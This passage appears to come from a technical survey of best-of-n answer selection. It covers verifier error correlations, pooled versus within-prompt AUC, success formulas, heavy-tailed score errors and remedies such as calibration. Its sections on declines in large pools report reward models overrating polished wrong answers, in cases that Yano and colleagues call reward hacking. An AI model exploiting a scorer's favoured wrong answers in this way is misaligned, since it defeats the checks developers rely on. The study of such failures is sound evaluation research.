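The pooled correlation was 0.530, with a 95% interval from 0.500 to 0.560. It had been 0.523 with both 2,000 and 4,000 groups. By Kish's formula, eight answers with a correlation of 0.530 count as 1.70 independent ones for estimating an average error rate. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.657 and the effective count was 1.43. Xin calls that result preliminary because it comes from about 6,500 groups and has no interval. The larger model also ran in compressed form, so the two models differ in more than size.

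The correlation depended strongly on the form of the final answer.

| Form of the final answer | Groups, 1.5B model | Correlation, 1.5B model | Correlation, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent or degree sign | 109 | −0.001 | not available |
| Unit written as text | 2,444 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Trailing space | 1,723 | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 | 0.524 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 | 0.608 |
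| Other symbolic answer | 7,550 | 0.586 | 0.715 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.660 | 0.429 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.664 | 0.697 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.685 | 0.594 |

Correlations were near zero for differences that a verifier can remove by tidying the text, and much higher for forms that it must parse. Estimates for the rarer forms are unstable. Xin's value for large numbers was 0.0 with 29 groups and 0.660 with 243. Some of the 7B values come from as few as 41 groups.

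Each of these figures describes how errors vary between prompts whose answers take the same form. None of them is a family error in the sense of the worked example, which is a difference between forms among the answers to one prompt. Measuring that would require comparing, say, the fractions and the decimals within each group of eight.

Xin also recalculated the advantages that GRPO would assign under each verifier. In 65% to 67% of groups, all eight answers received the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the rewards provided no training signal. If every problem had the same success rate, only 9% to 10% of groups would be uniform. Xin points out that differences in problem difficulty would widen this gap even with a perfect verifier. Between any two verifiers, at most 0.18% of advantages had opposite signs, and at most 0.83% of groups contained such a reversal.

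Counting sign reversals understates how much the verifiers disagree. Uniform groups made up 67.0% of the total under the strict verifier and 64.8% under the loose one, so at least 2.2% of groups changed from uniform to mixed, but only 0.53% contained a reversed sign. The count evidently leaves out advantages that change from zero to a nonzero value, as happens when a strict verifier rejects a whole group and a looser one accepts part of it. Comparing these verifiers also cannot detect a mistake that all four make.

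### What counted as an error

Identifying a verifier's error requires knowing the correct verdict. Xin defines the error as an indicator that equals 1 when the verifier errs, but does not explain how the calculation identified those cases. The paper states only that the correlations come from comparing the verifiers' verdicts with the answer keys and do not depend on human labels. People labeled only 5,556 of the 199,984 answers. Xin selected these individually, balancing them by answer form and by whether the verifiers agreed, so they do not form complete groups of eight.

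If the calculation counted rejections as errors, then 0.530 partly or wholly measures how much the problems differ in difficulty. Even a perfect verifier could then give a similar figure, since Bay and Yearick's correlations for correctness alone ranged from 0.40 to 0.61. The effective count of 1.70 would describe how little eight attempts show about a model's general accuracy, and would provide no information about the verifier.

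The paper's other figures allow a rough check. Under the loose verifier, 26% of answers were accepted and 65% of groups were uniform, so the correlation between acceptances must lie between 0.48 and 0.77, depending on how evenly the mixed groups were divided. The value 0.530 is within this range, though near the low end. The width of the reported interval is evidence against this interpretation. If errors were as common as rejections, 24,998 groups should give an interval of about ±0.01. The reported interval is ±0.03, which might happen if errors were much rarer. The published numbers are not enough to tell which interpretation is right. Until someone checks by labeling all eight answers in a few hundred groups, 0.530 is a poor basis for assumptions about another verifier.

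### Correlation from difficulty alone

Even correctly identified errors can be correlated merely because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer and independently rejects each correct one with probability 0.2, whatever its format. The policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half. The verifier therefore errs on 20% of answers to the first half and none to the second, or 10% overall. The probability that it misjudges both of two answers to a randomly chosen prompt is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, compared with 0.1² = 0.01 if the errors were independent. The correlation between the errors is (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.11.

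Xin acknowledges that the pooled correlation may include this effect. Grouping the results by answer form helps only partly, because problems with the same answer form still differ in difficulty.

A more direct method is to calculate the correlation of false rejections among correct answers only, and the correlation of false acceptances among wrong answers only. In the example, the correlation among correct answers is zero, as it should be. However, prompts then contribute unequal numbers of answers, so the formula needs an adjusted average for k, and a prompt with only one correct answer provides no within-prompt information about false rejections.

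### Pooling across prompts

Pooling can also make a scorer look better at choosing than it is. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a scorer separates right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scorer separates them no better than chance.

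Suppose the policy solves an easy prompt 80% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and the scorer gives 0.8 to every answer to the easy prompt and 0.2 to every answer to the hard one. Its AUC within each prompt is 0.5, so best-of-n chooses at random. But when answers to both prompts are pooled, a right answer usually comes from the easy prompt and a wrong one from the hard prompt. The right answer then scores higher with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ties with probability 0.32, so the pooled AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

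*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured a milder form of this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. An AI agent attempted each of 492 problems 22 times, and a language model estimated the probability that each attempt was correct. The AUC was 0.79 when Iyengar pooled all the attempts and 0.75 within a problem. The average score for a problem correlated at 0.59 with the agent's success rate on it. Most of this scorer's ability therefore remains within a problem, though we could not have learned that from the pooled AUC alone. Iyengar removes the difference by fitting a separate shift in scores for each problem.

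The gap can be much larger. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined GPT-5's scores for answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference labels was 0.47 overall and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer of four achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Coarse scoring contributed, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of pairs.

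### Prompts with no variation

A developer who discards prompts on which the verdicts are all right or all wrong, because they look uninformative, can reverse the sign of the estimated correlation. Suppose a verifier judges two candidates for each of 100 prompts. It makes no error on 90 prompts, misjudges both candidates on five, and misjudges one candidate on the other five. The error rate is 7.5%, both verdicts are wrong for 5% of prompts, and the correlation is 0.64. If the developer keeps only the five prompts with one error and one correct verdict, the estimate becomes −1.

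When errors are rare, the estimate depends on a few prompts, and if there are none, the formula divides zero by zero. A correlation near zero is also ambiguous. Xin's values for units and percent signs could mean that errors were independent, or that almost none or almost all of those answers counted as errors. Error rates by answer form would help to distinguish these cases, but the paper doesn't give them for the full set of groups.

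Within-prompt AUC can be calculated only for prompts whose candidates include both right and wrong answers, which are the prompts where a better choice of candidate can change the outcome.

### Labels that share the scorer's faults

An error goes uncounted if the reference label contains the same error. Xin's annotators saw the answer key when they labeled the answers. If the key was wrong, a verifier and an annotator could both reject a correct answer, and the verifier's verdict would count as right. The annotators agreed on all 200 answers that both labeled. Xin considers this agreement higher than expected and notes that a shared bias could have produced it.

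Tests for computer programs can have a similar fault. For one set of programming problems, Iyengar uses the public tests as the verifier and the full test suite, which includes the public tests, as the ground truth. A correct program that fails a faulty public test therefore counts as wrong under both. This comparison can detect false acceptances but never false rejections, so it can't measure how false rejections are correlated.

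Faulty labels distort the correlation in other ways. Random mistakes by raters add to the variance within prompts, which lowers the correlation. In the worked example, rater noise with variance 2 on each answer would raise the total variance from 7.42 to 9.42 and reduce the correlation from 0.51 to 0.40. But if one person rates every answer to a prompt, that person's generosity on the prompt shifts all the errors together and raises the correlation. Giving the answers to different raters turns this shared fault into random noise.

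### Learned reward models

No published study appears to have split a learned reward model's error into prompt-wide, family and candidate-specific parts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applies a suitable method to a different problem, splitting language models' errors in scoring classroom transcripts into parts due to the transcript, the scoring-sheet item, the model and the prompt style. The transcripts are not answers sampled from one policy, and the main analysis squares the errors, so it doesn't distinguish overrating from underrating.

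*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) is the closest study of reward models. Its training method splits a model's squared error into a within-prompt part and a part for the prompt's average, but it reports correlations for scores rather than for errors. On HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for helpfulness, differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores for each of 18 scorers, compared with 26% for the human ratings. On the later HelpSteer2 set, the range was 34% to 64% for six reward models, while the ratings had almost no variance between prompts.

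Part of this excess reflects real differences in answer quality between prompts rather than error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the top-scoring 30% of all the HelpSteer answers, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the scorer's average for separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction removed the scorer's average differences between prompts, and it lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

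They also removed from the HelpSteer2 scores the part that five human ratings of each answer could predict. The between-prompt share of the remainder was between 0.35 and 0.74, which is 0.01 to 0.10 higher than that of the original scores. This is the closest available figure to an error correlation for learned reward models, but it may be too high. If the raters mainly compared answers to the same prompt, their ratings would miss real differences between prompts, and those differences would be counted as error.

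Landesberg's figures permit a similar estimate for a judge. Between prompts lay 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of that in the labels. After scaling both to variance 1, the within-prompt covariance is 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06, which leaves 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41 between prompts. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so

between-prompt error variance = 0.74 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.73

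within-prompt error variance = 0.26 + 0.19 − 2 × 0.06 = 0.33

The error correlation is then 0.73/1.06, or about 0.69. If the published shares come from raw averages of four answers, without the correction for chance in the mean-square formula, the correlation is about 0.58. Both estimates are for a mixed pool, because the four answers came from two sizes of Llama model and, for the smaller one, two system prompts. Candidates sampled from a single policy could have a different correlation.

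Neither data set includes an estimate of family error, so the part of a learned reward model's error that can make a larger pool return worse answers remains unmeasured.

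## Predicting how often the selected answer is right

The reliable way to predict how often best-of-n returns a correct answer is to apply the formula for independent candidates to each prompt, using that prompt's own rates, and then average the results over prompts. The scorer's average error rates are not enough, because prompts differ in difficulty and in how often the scorer misjudges their answers, and the success rate is nonlinear in these quantities.

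Coverage predicted from an average solve rate is too high, sometimes by a lot. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Choosing among accepted answers

Consider a verifier that accepts or rejects each candidate, and a system that returns one of the accepted candidates at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure. For a given prompt, let p be the policy's solve rate, the probability that a candidate is correct. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

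a = p × (1 − false rejection rate)

and the probability that the verifier accepts it, correct or not, is

s = a + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

Iyengar's formula for one policy is then

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Choosing an accepted candidate at random is the same as shuffling the pool and returning the first candidate that the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts at least one of the n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The first accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

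With one candidate, the formula reduces to a, so a verifier can't raise the success rate but can lower it by rejecting a correct answer. On SWE-bench Verified, requiring a judge's score of at least 0.5 lowered an agent's single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. As the pool grows, success approaches a ceiling of a/s. False acceptances matter less in small pools. Iyengar proves that they lower success by at most n times the average false acceptance rate, so at a rate of 0.1% they lower it by at most 0.8 percentage points in a pool of eight.

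Duplicated answers alone do not invalidate the formula, although Iyengar cautions that they could bias the predictions. Separately sampled candidates are still independent for a fixed prompt, even if half of them are the same text. The formula does fail if candidates share an opening or if the system removes duplicates before choosing.

### Evenly spread and concentrated errors

Suppose the policy's solve rate is 0.3 on every prompt, and the verifier never rejects a correct answer but accepts 10% of wrong ones on average. If that 10% rate is the same on every prompt, then a = 0.3 and s = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. With eight candidates, the probability of success is 0.81 × 0.975, or 79%.

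Suppose the verifier accepts every wrong answer on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. On that tenth, the system chooses at random and succeeds 30% of the time, however many candidates the policy generates. On the other prompts, every accepted answer is correct, so success equals coverage, which is 94%. The average success rate is 88%, nine points higher than when the same errors are spread evenly.

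False rejections have the opposite effect. Suppose the solve rate is 0.5 and the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers on average but accepts no wrong ones. If it rejects 20% on every prompt, then a and s are both 0.4, and eight candidates give 98% success. If it instead rejects every correct answer on a fifth of the prompts, the system always fails on those prompts, and overall success is 80%.

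| Errors | Eight candidates, spread evenly | Eight candidates, concentrated | Unlimited candidates, spread evenly | Unlimited candidates, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false acceptance, solve rate 0.3 | 79% | 88% | 81% | 93% |
| 20% false rejection, solve rate 0.5 | 98% | 80% | 100% | 80% |

These cases are not in Iyengar's paper, but the reason for the difference follows from the formula, which can also be written as

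success = a × (1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … + (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹)

Raising the false acceptance rate raises s in proportion and leaves a unchanged. Each power of (1 − s) then falls at a decreasing rate, so the first false acceptances on a prompt reduce success the most. Success is therefore a *convex* function of the false acceptance rate, and moving errors from many prompts to a few that already have many raises average success.

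Success is a *concave* function of the false rejection rate, so each further increase lowers success by more than the last. If the verifier rejects a few correct answers, it can still select another from the pool, but not if it rejects them all. Success is also concave in the solve rate, provided that the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Pooling false rejection rates or solve rates across prompts therefore makes a forecast too high, while pooling false acceptance rates makes it too low.

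In both examples, concentrating the errors raises their correlation from 0 to 1 without changing the average error rate. The correlation is among wrong answers for false acceptances and among correct answers for false rejections. So for a given average rate and equally hard prompts, correlation makes false acceptances less harmful and false rejections more harmful.

Real tests can be close to the concentrated case. Iyengar used 80,403 programs to check the public tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. On most problems, the tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many.

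### When errors depend on difficulty

The comparison changes if the verifier's errors fall mainly on easy or hard prompts. If the verifier accepts every candidate for a prompt, the chance of selecting a correct one falls from coverage to the solve rate. Nothing is lost if the policy always or never solves the prompt. With eight candidates, the loss peaks at 65 percentage points, at a solve rate of about 0.26. With larger pools, it peaks on harder prompts.

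This dependence can reverse the advantage of concentrated false acceptances. Suppose a tenth of the prompts have a solve rate of 0.25, and the policy either always or never solves each of the others. With eight candidates per prompt, a false acceptance rate of 10% on every prompt gives 74% success on that tenth. If all the false acceptances fall on that tenth, success there is 25%. Success on the other prompts is the same in both cases.

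False rejections concentrated on some of the prompts lower the success rate more when those prompts are easy. Suppose half the prompts have a solve rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the verifier rejects 20% of correct answers on average. With eight candidates per prompt, the success rate is 74% if the rejection rate is the same on every prompt. If the verifier instead rejects every correct answer on a fifth of the prompts and none on the rest, the success rate is 67% when that fifth is all hard prompts and 58% when it is all easy ones.

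Iyengar found that the acceptance rates of eight language-model judges varied with difficulty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlations were 0.54 for correct answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. With 16 candidates, a majority vote of nine calls raised success by 3.3 points over one call to a random judge. A forecast from pooled judge rates predicted a gain of 7.3 points, and one that kept each question's answers and judge verdicts together predicted 3.3.

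A majority vote of judges raises the ceiling a/s only if it lowers the ratio of false acceptances to correct ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, it did not. One call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones, while nine calls accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes accepting such answers more certain. Success changed by no more than 0.3 points.

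A verifier's error rate also depends on the policy. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, an extended set of tests was used to identify wrong programs. Of these, 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, had passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A developer who changes the policy therefore needs to measure the verifier's errors again.

### Choosing the highest score

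Many systems return the candidate with the highest score instead of choosing among accepted ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the success of this method as a weighted average of accuracy over score ranks. Let Q(u) be the probability that an answer is correct if its score is at percentile u among all the answers the policy could give to the prompt. Then

success = the average of Q(u) over u from 0 to 1, with weight n·uⁿ⁻¹

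The same weight gives the winner's expected score, and Gui and colleagues credit earlier work for the identity. The identity uses only ranks within a prompt, so prompt-wide error does not affect it. It still holds when the curves for individual prompts are averaged into one.

The winner comes from the top ranks more often as the pool grows. It is among the top 1% of the policy's answers 4% of the time with four candidates, 15% with 16, and 47% with 64.

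An additional candidate changes the choice only if it outranks the current winner, and it helps only if accuracy is higher at its rank than at the current winner's. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, a larger pool can't reduce the success rate. If accuracy rises to a single peak and then falls, the success rate also has at most one peak as the pool grows, so a developer can stop enlarging the pool once the success rate stops improving. But the success rate averaged over many prompts may have several peaks, even if each prompt has only one.

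A developer can use one pool of labeled answers to estimate how often the top-scoring answer would be correct in any smaller pool. Suppose the developer has four scored answers for each of many prompts, and the answers, ranked from lowest to highest score, are correct 20%, 50%, 90% and 60% of the time on average. One random answer is correct 55% of the time. Among the six possible pairs, the second-lowest answer has the higher score in one, the third-lowest in two and the highest in three, so the higher-scoring answer of two is correct (50 + 2 × 90 + 3 × 60)/6 ≈ 68% of the time. The top-scoring answer of three is correct 67.5% of the time, and the top-scoring answer of four 60%.

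Data from small pools can't rule out a decline in larger ones. Gui and colleagues prove that a change confined to the top fraction δ of ranks alters the success rate by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ in a pool of n candidates. A fault in the top 0.1% can therefore lower the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points in a pool of 16, but by as much as 63 points in a pool of 1,000.

### A favored wrong family at the top ranks

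If the scorer overrates a family of wrong answers, this curve dips at the top ranks. Suppose that accuracy equals the percentile up to the 95th, so that an answer at the 80th percentile is correct 80% of the time, and that the top 5% of answers all share the same error. The highest-scoring of n answers is then correct with probability n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

| n | Success with the wrong family | Success if accuracy kept rising |
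|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 80% |
| 16 | 39% | 94% |
| 64 | 4% | 98% |

If the family is less strongly favored, its answers mix with others at the top ranks, and the dip is shallower. A family that appears on a tenth of the prompts lowers the averaged curve by at most a tenth. Success on those prompts can still fall sharply while average success keeps rising.

### Normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

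Success can also decline without a favored family if very large errors are common enough. Gui and colleagues analyzed a scorer whose error is independent of true quality, which has an upper and a lower limit. A very high score can come from a good answer with a large error or from a worse answer with an even larger one. Accuracy at the top ranks depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

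For example, if quality is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, a score of 4 means an error of 3 for a correct answer and 4 for a wrong one. With a solve rate of 0.3, the odds that the answer is correct are 0.3/0.7 times the ratio of the error's probability density at 3 to its density at 4. The table shows the resulting accuracy for three error distributions, each with standard deviation 1.

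| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 4 | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 39% |

The density of normal errors falls by a larger and larger factor with each unit, so accuracy keeps improving with the score. The density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor with each unit, so accuracy levels off above the solve rate. Student's t has *heavy tails*, meaning its density falls by a smaller and smaller factor with each unit. An error of 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10, and at still higher scores the two possible errors become almost equally likely. The score then gives almost no information about quality, and accuracy returns to the solve rate. Selecting from a huge pool is therefore no better than picking one answer at random, although a moderate pool can give much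 better results.

These results depend on the distribution of a single candidate's error and don't require errors to be correlated between candidates. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of quality lower the success rate only to that of random choice. If the scorer favors a family of wrong answers, the success rate can fall further, because the error raises the scores of wrong answers only.

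The best pool size depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. For Student's t errors and a solve rate of 0.5, Gui and colleagues calculate that success peaks at about 5 candidates with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22 to 24 with five. In simulations with pools of up to 512, they found clear declines in success for every distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. They found none with 30 degrees of freedom, where the tails are nearly normal and the eventual decline would appear only in a much larger pool.

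In these simulations, Gui and colleagues use "correlation" to mean the correlation between score and quality, not between the errors of two candidates. For their heaviest-tailed errors, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With errors like these, a more accurate scorer therefore delays and reduces the decline but does not prevent it.

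Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they vary more for bad answers than for good ones, because the highest scores then come mostly from the answers whose errors vary most. In one simulation, the quality of the selected answer fell in large pools even though the scorer ranked answers with 83% accuracy overall.

### Correct and wrong answers with different spreads

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reaches a similar result by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores, adding a second candidate raises the chance of selecting a correct answer when correct answers have the higher mean score. In very large pools, the selected answer comes from the group with the larger standard deviation.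 The chance of selecting a correct answer therefore rises and then falls as the pool grows if correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, and falls and then rises if wrong answers have the higher mean but correct answers have the larger standard deviation.

They estimate the pool size at which wrong answers catch up as

exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

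Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1, the estimate is about 7 candidates, and if they differ by 2, it is about 3,000. The formula approximates the expected maximum as √(2 ln n), which is inaccurate for small pools, so the smaller figure is only a rough guide. But the larger figure shows that a scorer can meet the condition for an eventual decline and still be safe at any pool size a developer would use.

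Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, using 2,878 problem-policy pairs with 10,000 answers each. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, they had the higher mean but wrong answers had the larger standard deviation, so the normal model predicts an eventual decline.

Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising for the reward models whose full curves Yano and colleagues report. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% with 32 candidates to 39.5% with 8,192. In the cases they classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. When 8,192 candidates are drawn from 10,000 answers, a few top-scoring answers largely determine the result on each problem, so part of this fall is due to chance if Yano and colleagues identified the cases by the drop in accuracy.

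They also propose a rule for stopping early that needs no correctness labels. It fits two normal distributions to the scores for a prompt and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. With the same reward model, the rule reduced the number of candidates by 28% at the largest pool size and barely changed average accuracy, which was 39.4%. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, but most of the loss remained. A favored wrong family could form the distribution with the higher mean, and the rule would then treat its answers as correct.

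### Declines in ordinary pools

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data with 32 answers per prompt, sampled from four policies from 2024. The data cover five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested 13 learned reward models on each task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four top-scoring answers were at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems.

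Only one of the six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, met the strict test for success that rises and then falls. Success peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 points at 32. Three others were clearly harmful from the start. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 candidates was worse than choosing at random by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 17.1 with InternLM2-7B.

The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, were more often valid Python, and more often had an explanation outside the code. This is consistent with the reward models overrating a family of well-presented answers, but it does not show that presentation caused the high scores.

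The results also depended on the policy. With Eurus-RM-7B, the fall from the peak to 32 candidates was 17.8 points for answers from Claude 3 Haiku and 1.1 points for answers from Llama 3 8B. A pool size that is safe for one policy may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same scorer and prompts.

Accuracy at the top ranks predicted where a smaller pool would help on held-out prompts (AUC 0.983). Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well (AUC 0.972), and the data do not show a reliable difference between the two. In these pools, the scorers that failed at the top also ranked answers poorly overall.

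In a controlled experiment, Gui and colleagues made success on mathematics decline by changing the scorer's input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the same answers in several formats. Success showed no reliable decline when the reward model was given both the question and the answer, but with the answer alone it peaked at four candidates and fell by 6.0 points at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8).

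The missing question was probably not the whole cause. The answer-only format also presented the answer as if the user had written it. Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline when they kept the usual roles and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, or when they paired each answer with the wrong question.

Pool size and averaging explain much of the apparent conflict between these rare declines and the 71% figure from Yano and colleagues. Gui and colleagues measured average success in pools of at most 32 or 256. The 71% figure is the share of individual problems that meet a condition for decline in pools of unlimited size. Average success can rise even when success on some problems declines, as Yano and colleagues' results show.

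### Forecasts from a small labeled sample

A developer needs labeled answers to estimate the rates in these formulas. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits the distribution of solve rates and verifier errors across tasks to a small labeled sample, usually 8 to 64 answers per task. It then applies the success formula and averages the result over the fitted distribution. Iyengar compared SPLIT's forecasts for larger pools with those of a power-law curve fitted to success at small pool sizes. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

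| Forecast | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers, simulated verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accepted answers, CodeContests public tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Accepted answers, HumanEval tests | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Accepted answers, SWE-bench Verified judge | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Highest score, SWE-bench Verified judge | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |

SPLIT has its largest advantages with the simulated verifier and the software judge. With the simulated verifier, success levels off while the power law keeps predicting growth. With real tests, the advantage is less than one point, and SPLIT does worse for coverage and for selection by highest score. The highest-score forecast is very sensitive to the top of the score distribution. On SWE-bench Verified with 16 candidates, it was 2.4 points too high with the measured tails and 7.4 points too low when Iyengar replaced them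 with normal tails.

SPLIT was better at choosing how to spend a fixed budget on different models, more candidates or more verification. In each of Iyengar's main tests, a version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one of them. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for one of its answers.

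Using separate verifier rates for each task also helped in choosing the minimum judge score for accepting an attempt at a software problem. The choice made with pooled rates lost 2.36 points compared with the best choice, but the loss fell to 0.33 when the rates varied by task. In other tests, Iyengar found that treating different models' failures and repeated judge calls as independent raised the loss from 0.54 to 1.69 points on MATH and from 0.11 to 0.53 on GPQA.

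These decisions can be good even when the forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH, the largest forecast error among the available options averaged 11 points, but the chosen option was only 0.54 points below the best. Most of the forecast error was shared by all the options, so it canceled when SPLIT compared them. Prompt-wide error cancels in the same way when best-of-n compares candidates.

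## Choosing a remedy for shared errors

A remedy for scoring errors improves the choice of candidate only if it changes the order of the leading candidates. If a scorer's ratings vary at random between readings, averaging several readings helps. If the scorer misjudges a whole family of answers in every reading, averaging won't remove the error, and the developer needs a scorer with different faults or candidates from outside the family.

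Adding different kinds of candidates helps when the scorer underrates a family of correct answers. Suppose a verifier rejects answers written as decimals, and on some prompts the policy always writes decimals. Adding a few answers written as fractions can help on those prompts, while sampling more from the same policy can't. Adding different candidates helps much less when the scorer overrates a family of wrong answers. If the scorer ranks that family above everything else and the policy produces it 5% of the time, the scorer will pick one of those wrong answers in 96% of pools of 64. Drawing half of each pool from a policy that never makes the mistake lowers this only to about 80%, because one overrated answer is enough to win.

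Coverage still limits any remedy that only chooses among existing candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) notes that this limit holds even when candidates aren't independent, so it also applies to pools that a system has deliberately diversified.

### Thresholds and comparisons across prompts

Prompt-wide error needs a remedy only if the system compares scores across prompts or with a fixed threshold. For such comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models so that each prompt's average score matched the average human rating of its answers. Selecting the top 30% of a mixed set of answers by these models' scores gave better answers than using models trained with shuffled averages or with none. This held in every training run, on two sets of ratings and at two model sizes. Calibrating the averages therefore works better than subtracting them, which also discards real differences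 in quality between prompts.

The model that was best at ranking answers to the same prompt chose a lower-rated set of answers than the calibrated model did. A developer might therefore use the first model to pick the best answer to each prompt and the calibrated model to decide whether to return it. Calibration can still fail on new prompts, which have no ratings, because the model has to generalize from its training prompts.

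### Repeated scoring and merged duplicates

Scoring the same answer k times and averaging the scores divides the variance of the judge's random noise by k but leaves the rest of the error unchanged. Suppose the errors within a prompt have variance 2, of which 0.2 is noise between readings. Four readings reduce the total only to 1.85 and require four times as much scoring. Zhang and Martinez found that ten repeated verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones, which suggests that repeated readings often help this little. Averaging has no effect with a reward model that always gives the same text the same score.

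Merging duplicates can correct a noisy judge's bias toward common answers. Averaging the scores of each answer's copies removes that bias but can create a bias toward rare answers, because their averages are noisier. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the largest overestimate among ten answers that each appear once is about 0.77 on average, while the average score of an answer with 45 copies is usually off by less than 0.1. It is better to merge first and then score every distinct answer the same number of times.

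Merging does not remove family error, because the average of several inflated scores is still too high. It can also combine answers that deserve different scores.

### Temperature and varied prompts

The *sampling temperature* controls how often a policy writes less likely words. Raising it produces more varied answers but usually lowers their average quality. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, but lowered the average quality of a single answer in 25 of those 38.

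Higher coverage does not ensure a better selected answer. *CarBoN* (2025) measured selected accuracy for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, with pools of up to 64 candidates. Lower temperatures gave higher accuracy at every pool size, and accuracy dropped sharply at 1.6. However, extra candidates added little at the lowest temperatures.

The best temperature also depends on problem difficulty. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), more varied sampling helped on hard problems but lowered the success rate of a single attempt on easy and medium ones. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) found that even the theoretically best mix of temperatures in one pool usually improved coverage only modestly over a single temperature tuned to the pool size.

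Varying the prompt can change the method as well as the wording of an answer. Suppose a model given one instruction solves half the problems 40% of the time and never solves the others, and a second instruction reverses the two halves. Eight attempts with either instruction alone give 49% coverage. If each attempt uses one of the two at random, every problem has a 20% solve rate, and eight attempts give 83% coverage. Choosing the instruction separately for each attempt keeps the attempts independent for a fixed problem.

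Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) by inserting ideas for solving the problem into the prompt. With ideas from four models, GPT-4o-mini's coverage in 100 attempts rose from 78.5% to 87.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 73% to 79% on MATH. Irrelevant ideas, such as suggestions for baking recipes, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question.

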